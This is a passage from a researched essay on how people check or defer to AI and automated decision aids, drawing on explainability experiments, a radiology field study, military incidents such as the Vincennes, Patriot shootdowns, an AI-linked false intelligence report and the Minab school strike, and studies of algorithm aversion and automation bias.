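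The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people could already see those mistakes themselves, and so learned to be wary of the AI.

They also tried giving people an argument for each of the two likeliest answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because they still didn't know which answer was right. Doubt alone would be more useful in a warning center, where an officer who doubts an alarm can telephone somebody with another sensor. A plain confidence score already largely showed people which answers to doubt. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest scores.

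### Separate verdicts from separate sources

Showing a separate result for each sensor seems a promising alternative to explaining the overall assessment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the seller's price for a used car was reasonable, using photographs, a list of specifications and advice from a language model. Some people saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group also got written explanations.

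| Display | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% |
| With both | 77% | 35% |

When the display showed more information, participants mostly just agreed with the AI more often. Their average accuracy rose from 61.8 percent with the least detailed display to 66.9 percent with the most detailed. Copying the AI every time would have scored 75 percent. When participants overruled it, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

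When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, the agreement raised people's acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and cut their rejection of wrong ones from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Visible disagreement had almost no effect on either figure.

The researchers had set the AI to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Agreement between an infrared satellite and a radar is usually strong evidence, so the experiment more closely resembles a case where two scores share a weakness, such as two classifiers trained on the same archive. The used-car verdicts all came from one language model, GPT-5.1, but people treated them as if two appraisers had agreed. A warning display could at least show which scores depend on the same sensor, though whether crews would heed the label is an open question.

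Participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not discover that agreement meant nothing. Warning crews usually do find out whether a launch was real. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, covers ten studies that told people whether their decisions were right, on tasks from baggage screening to predicting basketball games.

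The used-car result is consistent with an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added nothing further. That finding is an average, and explanations sometimes do help people reject errors, as they did at Siemens. A theory of when explanations help would be more useful to a warning center than the average.

### The cost of checking

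In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier for a person to check than to work out themselves. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person can verify this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall. A list of the features that influenced an answer rarely makes checking easier, because it describes how the AI reached the answer without helping the person tell whether the answer is true.

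To support this, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies:

- In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone.
- In 5, it did allow verification, and the pair did better than either alone.
- In 3, the pair did better than either alone without verification, but it did so with only the AI's answers and confidence scores too.

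The close fit between Fok and Weld's account and the study results is suspect, because they already knew the results when they themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. A fairer test would vary only how much effort checking takes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. An AI named one of four exits from a maze and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

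The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") took much more effort to follow and was no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. This result is less impressive because the blue line was an error alarm, and software that could detect the crossing could have looked for another path. Even the ordinary paths were unusually helpful, since they had a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong. The heatmaps in the chest X-ray tests described earlier mostly lacked such a flaw when the classifier was wrong.

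The theory accounts for much of the other evidence too. A factory worker can quickly check a highlighted component against the reference picture, but a faint shadow on a lung often stays doubtful however long someone looks at it. Following a written argument about a law question takes about as much thought as answering the question. The theory also fits the evidence on misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment. Fok and Weld note that a path through a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, a box around an intact bar doesn't prove that the other 80 are intact.

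The theory explains the apartment-price results less well. It predicts that a formula will be useless if it doesn't help people verify a price, but the formula did harm, so distraction must be part of the explanation. The theory also doesn't explain why highlighted words helped people catch errors in book reviews but hindered them with beer reviews, since both kinds of highlight were equally easy to check. What people already knew about the answer apparently mattered more.

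*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reexamined an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Fok and Weld had classed explanations for deceptive reviews as impossible to verify. The findings can be compatible because Fok and Weld's claim is about people with explanations doing better than either the person or the machine could alone. People are poor at spotting deception, so an explanation can improve their decisions merely by persuading them to follow a better machine.

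Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of scoring reliance. If two alarms have the same evidence behind them but one is real and the other false, an officer who accepts both gets credit for one and blame for the other, although the decisions were equally sensible. They would rather ask whether the officer followed whichever party, human or machine, was more likely to be right. That seems fairer for judging an individual officer. It matters less when researchers compare groups that saw the same cases, because the same bad luck affects both groups.

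### A scratch and a launch warning

A heatmap that highlights a scratch is useful because the scratch is the defect, so a worker who has looked at the highlighted spot has little left to decide.

Suppose a launch warning comes with a list of weights, like the points for speed, altitude and brightness in the earlier Shapley example. An officer can read the list in a few seconds, but it can't confirm that there is a missile. To check, the officer would have to open the infrared detections and judge whether they look like a plume, and the list doesn't make that any faster. If Fok and Weld are right, the list won't help the crew reject false alarms, and the other experiments suggest that it may make the crew more likely to accept them.

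A heatmap over the infrared image would save the officer time in a cluttered scene, but it would not show whether the bright spot was a plume or a glint. Fok and Weld call an AI error made for a credible reason "plausible but wrong". The results from the radiologists are probably more relevant here than those from the factory workers, because the radiologists had to interpret the highlighted area.

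An explanation that cites facts the crew can look up, for example that a particular radar has tracked the object since 2:25, would be the closest equivalent to a path through a maze. If the crew checked that radar and found nothing, it would have a strong reason to doubt the alarm, much as officers did in June 1980. The explanation wouldn't have to reflect how the classifier reached its score. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, such faithfulness matters less than whether a person can check the answer. On that view, a program that searched for the sensor most likely to contradict the alarm would help the crew more than an exact account of the alarm's causes, even if the classifier had never used that sensor.

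However, if the crew checked the cited radar and it showed nothing, the classifier might still have detected a real launch with another sensor, so they would have to keep looking, whereas many people in the chocolate experiment stopped. The radar might also be out of range, as the Soviet radars were when Petrov first had to decide.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. The bonus in the maze study suggests that a crew would look hard at a warning of 200 missiles, because so much depends on the answer. It would have much less reason to check each routine track that False Track Reduction labeled doubtful. A program that misses a launch may also give the crew no explanation to check. The simulated AI in the chocolate factory drew no box when it overlooked a fault, and in the harder experiment people then missed about half of those faults too.

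## Opaque and open displays in hospitals and conventional war

Most people in these experiments lost little by trusting a machine that turned out to be wrong. Doctors and soldiers are responsible for the result, and they must fit any checking into a working day. Often they never learn whether the machine was right.

The closest thing to a field test of an opaque classifier comes from a large American teaching hospital. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists there for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. They recorded over 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI tools and some without. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a missile-warning crew.

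### Three departments with opaque tools

The hospital used a different AI tool in each of three departments. One circled possible nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on lung CT scans. Another marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of a child's bones from an x-ray of the hand. All three used neural networks, had good published test results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before they considered the tool's result.

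In every department, radiologists disagreed with the tool more often than not. On lung and breast images, it usually marked something that the radiologist had not. Because they couldn't see why it had reached a different result, the disagreements made them less sure of their own judgment. Their responses differed by department.

| Department | What they could examine | Time | Usual response to a disagreement |
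|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Hundreds of CT images from several angles, and earlier scans | Short, but they made time | Investigated the spot and often changed their opinion |
| Breast cancer | Eight mammogram images, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | Under three minutes a patient | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it |
| Bone age | One x-ray and a textbook of standard x-rays | Short | Looked at the same pictures again and kept their opinion |

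The lung radiologists had a good way to check the spots the tool circled. A blood vessel can look just like a nodule on a single image, so they scrolled through the neighboring images, where a vessel continues and a nodule stops abruptly. They also changed the contrast and looked up earlier scans, since a spot that hasn't grown in five years is probably harmless. When the tool circled three spots that one radiologist hadn't flagged, he examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognized two circled spots as bits of bone.

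Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", but none of it involved finding out how the tool worked. The radiologists used the circle as a suggestion about where to look and then judged the tissue themselves. This supports Fok and Weld's view that people mainly need an easy way to check the answer.

The breast radiologists also had other evidence to consult, but each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day, so one extra minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half. They also knew from years of experience that the tool marked many harmless calcium deposits, so they expected little from the extra minute. They also ignored the tool when it marked nothing. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the spot benign. The tool may have been right, although only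 the patient's later health could confirm that.

A mark on a mammogram also gave the radiologist less of the information they needed than a mark on a lung image did. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule and had fairly clear criteria for judging the ones they found. The breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether a spot was dangerous, and the tool gave them no help with that beyond marking the spot.

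Bone age was the easiest of the three tasks, but the radiologists couldn't check the tool at all. It gave ages such as 6 years 4 months, while their textbook had one standard picture for each year. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9. The tool put him at nearly 10, so she went back to the same x-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and kept her estimate. She and a colleague wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which they considered less reliable than the fingers. The tool's algorithm could produce a heatmap that might have shown them, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

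Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate when the tool helps resolve a real doubt, when they have time, and when they have detailed evidence to examine. That seems plausible, but the departments differed in all three ways, so we can't tell from the study which mattered most. In missile warning, the crew at Buckley resembles the lung radiologists because it can open the infrared detections behind a score. An officer who receives only a track and a score is more like the bone-age radiologist, who could only re-examine the same image.

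### Ignoring the machine

Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments mostly accepted or ignored the tool's results blindly. In nearly all of their examples, the radiologists ignored the results. In the mammography experiment described earlier, by contrast, even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

Two differences might explain this. The hospital's radiologists reached their own judgment before considering the tool's result, while those in the experiment saw the suggestion along with the image. The breast radiologists had also seen years of false marks, whereas the experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. People may therefore defer to an opaque tool in one setting and distrust an equally opaque one in another.

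The lung radiologists changed their minds more often and felt surer afterward, but the study doesn't show that they made better diagnoses, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no record of how the patients fared. If the tool made systematic mistakes, radiologists who engaged with it may have adopted some of them. Some of the added confidence may also have been unjustified. The radiologists were relieved when the tool, like them, found no nodules, but it had analyzed the same scan and could have missed the same nodule. The radiologists who dismissed the tool may often have been right.

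Some of the lung radiologists had come to depend on the tool. When it went offline one afternoon, one of them messaged and then called a technician, and worked on another case while she waited. When she learned the tool would not be back soon, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without it. Her extra search suggests that she usually left part of the work to the tool. But she had good reason to want it, because she had seen it catch nodules she had missed.

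The study covers one well-funded hospital with leading experts, and Lebovitz and colleagues expect less checking at poorer hospitals. The tools studied are also now old, and breast radiologists might give more attention to a tool with fewer false marks.

Other doctors have proposed avoiding the problem by dividing the work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol want the AI's tasks clearly separated from the radiologist's. Amin and colleagues' model leads to a similar conclusion, that either the person or the machine should decide alone when both have much the same information. Rajpurkar and Topol's article is an editorial, though, not a trial. In missile warning, a program that handled some tracks alone would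 also bring back the problem of tracks the crew never sees.

### An airliner that was climbing

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found from the recorded data that the airliner climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit it, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and sent a civilian transponder code. But members of the crew reported that it was descending and speeding up. Shortly before the captain fired, one of them reported its altitude as 7,800 feet, when it was about 12,000.

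The first error was an operator's report that the aircraft was sending a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas airport, which military planes also used, and had picked up a military plane on the ground there. Fogarty concluded that crew members then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The captain had less than four minutes to decide, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

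People often cite the Vincennes as proof that open data don't prevent errors. The case supports that claim, although the altitude data were less open than they might seem. The altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, not on the large display that the senior officers watched. Nothing indicated whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report and recommended looking into a way to show on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

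Such a label would have added a processing step between the radar and the captain, but it would have made the crew's mistake easier to catch, because anyone who glanced at the screen could have challenged a report that the aircraft was descending. So the least processed display isn't always the easiest to check, particularly for people under fire.

Later analysts have suggested a simpler cause. Aegis changed the airliner's track number when it matched its data with another ship's, and the old number went to a distant American plane that was descending. If somebody asked about the old number, the crew may have accurately described the American plane instead of the airliner. Both this explanation and Fogarty's could be partly true.

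The frigate USS Sides was nearby and tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because he detected no radar emissions from it. He had much the same data, so the data were good enough for a correct decision. But nobody was shooting at his ship, and his crew had not reported a fighter's code.

### A missile that was an aircraft

Patriot is an American air defense system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly planes that the system had misidentified as missiles. On March 23, one unit shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

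In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's computer had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the plane's flight path satisfied rules that people had written. The rules covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry judged them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery sent the plane an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the plane's transponder had failed.

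The crew then had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery. This made it hard to consult anyone else and left them without the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They were fully trained, but their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

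Any engineer with access to the software could have read the rule, but the crew had too little time and no second source of evidence, so to them it was about as opaque as a neural network. An explanation tool would have correctly shown that the plane was flying like an anti-radiation missile.

More data would have helped, but the crew would have had to wait for it. The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew who waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died. A missile-warning crew, by contrast, can spend a few minutes on a doubtful track without being hit.

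A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. During the invasion, Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very low rate of misclassification would eventually lead to a shootdown unless the crews caught the error.

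### The cargo of a Chinese ship

The errors of 1988 and 2003 involved radar tracks. In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four anonymous people.

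*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account more fully. An analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

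The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. People have some reason to be cautious about a chatbot's answer, but when they read a report in the usual format, they will assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford University, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing much less of the sources.

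The readers needed to know that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion and which documents it had used. Their inability to follow a neural network's calculations was not really the problem. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for a record of data sources addresses this need, as long as the record stays with the answer when somebody pastes it into a new report. A fluent explanation from the chatbot would probably have made the report more convincing.

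The ship case is encouraging in one respect, because the original intelligence still existed and somebody could go back to it. But as in June 1980, forces had begun to move before anyone had finished checking.

Keating points out that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how the error came to light. An official may have read the manifest, questioned the analyst, or noticed that another agency disagreed, and each possibility suggests a different safeguard. Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias, but this goes beyond the evidence, because the analyst may have trusted the chatbot without looking at the sources or may have looked at them and misread them too. CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that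 its destination is unknown.

### A school in an old file

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. But the US military's target database still listed the building as a naval facility, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting.

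An officer who checked the target against its file would have found that they agreed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly observes that the people who reviewed targets shortly before the strikes had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. Access to the underlying data doesn't help much when those data are out of date. The evidence that could have saved the school was outside the file, in recent images and on the internet.

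An American military intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but used a tool that wasn't connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The software for developing targets also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking again, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

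Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, The New York Times (2026) quoted officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. In September, Bloomberg cited officials who had worked on an unpublished Pentagon review and said it had found four causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarizes these findings, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause.

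These accounts can be reconciled if people made the error and AI helped it go uncorrected. The military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of these targets years before, so that figure isn't the time anyone spent on each, but it gives some idea of how many old files needed rechecking at once.

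Reports disagree on whether AI also proposed targets. The Decoder writes that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. No public account so far describes a model examining evidence about the school and misjudging it. From what is known, then, an explanation of Maven's reasoning would have revealed only that the database listed the building as a naval facility.

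Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* adds that US Central Command, which ran the strikes, now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. This could be a real improvement if the software compares each file with new images and public maps, but a second program that reads the same old file would repeat the mistake. Even a good warning would help little if commanders can bypass it as they bypassed the last one.

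### Approving targets in Gaza

An opaque output may have mattered more in Gaza. According to Keating's summary of reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972*, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas. They did so despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

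If the magazine is right, the breast radiologists and the Israeli personnel both gave the machine's output very little scrutiny, but the radiologists kept their own opinions while the personnel approved the targets. The personnel may not have been fooled. An army that knows about a 10 percent error rate and keeps approving targets has decided to accept the errors, and clearer displays can't correct that decision. The commanders before Minab seem to have accepted old intelligence in much the same way.

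### Errors that never became public

All the military cases are known because something went wrong, or nearly did. The ship became news because American forces almost boarded it and four people talked. A chatbot's error that an analyst corrected, or that nobody noticed, would probably never reach a journalist. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often people catch a machine's mistakes, or whether they catch fewer when the machine is opaque. The hospital study is better in this respect because Lebovitz and colleagues observed ordinary days, but they couldn't tell which decisions were right.

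Few of the cases have a comparison. The USS Sides comes closest, but it differed from the USS Vincennes in more than its displays. Nobody can rerun the strike on Minab with a slower system and a fully staffed office to see whether a person would have found the school's website.

The evidence on Minab also comes mostly from leaks. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the Pentagon's report would not be released until after the November 3 election at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No published version has turned up since. The military may also have learned less from the strike than it could have. By early July it had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, Cohen reports, although one official said that the Pentagon's investigation was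 meant to replace it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

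## Surveys and advice-taking studies

The hospital's breast radiologists mostly ignored their opaque tool, while radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions. Surveys and experiments on advice might show which reaction is more common, but researchers tend to use the word "trust" for three different things they measure.

### Trust, use and changed answers

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Willingness to use a system is whether they would choose it over an alternative, usually before they have seen its output for the case at hand. Advice-taking is whether they change an answer after seeing the output, and it is the only one of the three that bears directly on second-guessing. An officer could rate a classifier as untrustworthy, approve its purchase, and still change his mind when it sounds an alarm.

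For numerical estimates, psychologists usually measure it like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer puts the chance of a real launch at 20 percent, sees a classifier's figure of 60 percent, and revises to 30 percent, the weight he gives the advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely.

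The best weight depends on how accurate each party is. Suppose both are estimating how many minutes remain before a missile lands, and their errors are unrelated and not biased in either direction. The average squared error is smallest when

weight = own error² / (own error² + advice error²)

If the officer is typically off by two minutes and the machine by one, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because including the officer's estimate no longer improves accuracy. Someone who doesn't know what the machine's estimate is based on can't tell which of these weights to use.

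An average weight of 0.25 may also come from a person who moves just as far toward wrong advice as toward right advice. The measure requires a first estimate made without the advice, so these studies provide little evidence about officers who see the score before forming an opinion.

### Before and after seeing an algorithm err

The best-known evidence of distrust is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model did the same. Some people first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some saw how 15 of their own did, some saw both, and some saw neither. Then they chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

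In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while the people missed by about 27. Over the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

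People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since missing by 23 percentiles may well have been worse than they expected. But their own forecasts were even less accurate, and seeing them hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

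No participant saw how the model weighed the facts, so the studies can't show what effect its opacity had. Participants also had to commit to either the model's forecasts or their own before seeing the ones that would count, so they couldn't accept some of the model's forecasts and reject others. The same team loosened this restriction in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) and found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

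*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that measured weight of advice, or how far people moved their estimates toward the advice they received. Lay people moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. They still gave both kinds of advice less weight than it deserved.

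This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is slightly worrying for warning centers, whose crews are also experienced.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it make mistakes. So people may start out fairly well disposed toward an algorithm and turn against it after seeing it err. Individuals vary a good deal, though. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between choosing a human decision-maker and choosing an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved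 toward the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others didn't.

### Understanding the machine and understanding the doctor

In 2019, Michael Yeomans and colleagues compared a computer program with people at predicting which jokes somebody would find funny. The program did better than strangers, friends and relatives, but people were reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood how a person picks a joke better than how the program does. A fuller explanation of how the program worked made them more willing to use it.

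Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found a similar reluctance toward medical AI in 2021, and traced part of it to people overestimating how well they understand doctors' decisions. People said they understood how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but rated their understanding much lower after trying to explain the process. Even before trying to explain either one, they claimed to understand the algorithm less well than the doctor. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it, and advertisements for a skin-cancer app drew more interest when they included such an explanation.

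On this evidence, opacity makes people somewhat less willing to use a machine, although the usual fear is that it makes them defer to it. Many of the explanation experiments point the same way, since people who saw explanations often agreed with the machine more, including when it was wrong. If so, people defer for reasons other than opacity, perhaps because the machine has usually been right, they are busy, or they have nothing else to go on.

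There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these findings. A patient who dislikes an algorithm can ask for a doctor, while a crew has to use whatever its commander has installed. Also, both teams changed how well people felt they understood the algorithm, but people can feel they understand an algorithm without being able to spot its errors. A short description of how a classifier separates plumes from glints might reassure an officer without helping him judge the track on his screen.

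### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had to identify pictured aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

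In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or switch. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether its recommendation was right.

People switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it must have agreed with about half of the first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They had no way of knowing that the advice was no better than chance.

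Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. They scored each person's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it and experience using it, then estimated how often people at each level would switch answers after advice from the algorithm.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
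| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but its right-hand end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Good judgment and distrust can also produce the same switching rate. In a supplementary analysis of people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn checked whether each switch corrected a mistake or spoiled a right answer. The share that corrected a mistake rose with AI background from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Switching at random would give a figure near 50 percent, so the people with the most background could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent. Knowing about AI may not be the reason,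 since the same people may have studied the aircraft more carefully.

Opacity was the same throughout. Neither the algorithm nor the analyst gave any reasons.

### Cadets and officers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

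| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Switched to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 18% | 8% |

The last row covers the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent, but these are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the AI was right.

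The cadets trusted AI slightly more than the public did but followed its errors less than half as often, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted their behavior badly. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at the task. The public scored barely above chance in the practice rounds, so they had little reason to stand by their first answers. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five rounds are a crude test of skill. The cadets were also all American and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

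Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", which means failing to follow correct advice, in about 45 percent of these rounds. That figure probably means very little. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent would mean that people failed to follow nearly all of its correct advice. The count must include many people whose first answer was already right and who so had no reason to switch.

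The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people from the public hardly distinguished between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, but it didn't help here because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. The cadets' responses also show that people can use records to choose between two opaque systems, though they still can't tell from a record which of one system's outputs are wrong.

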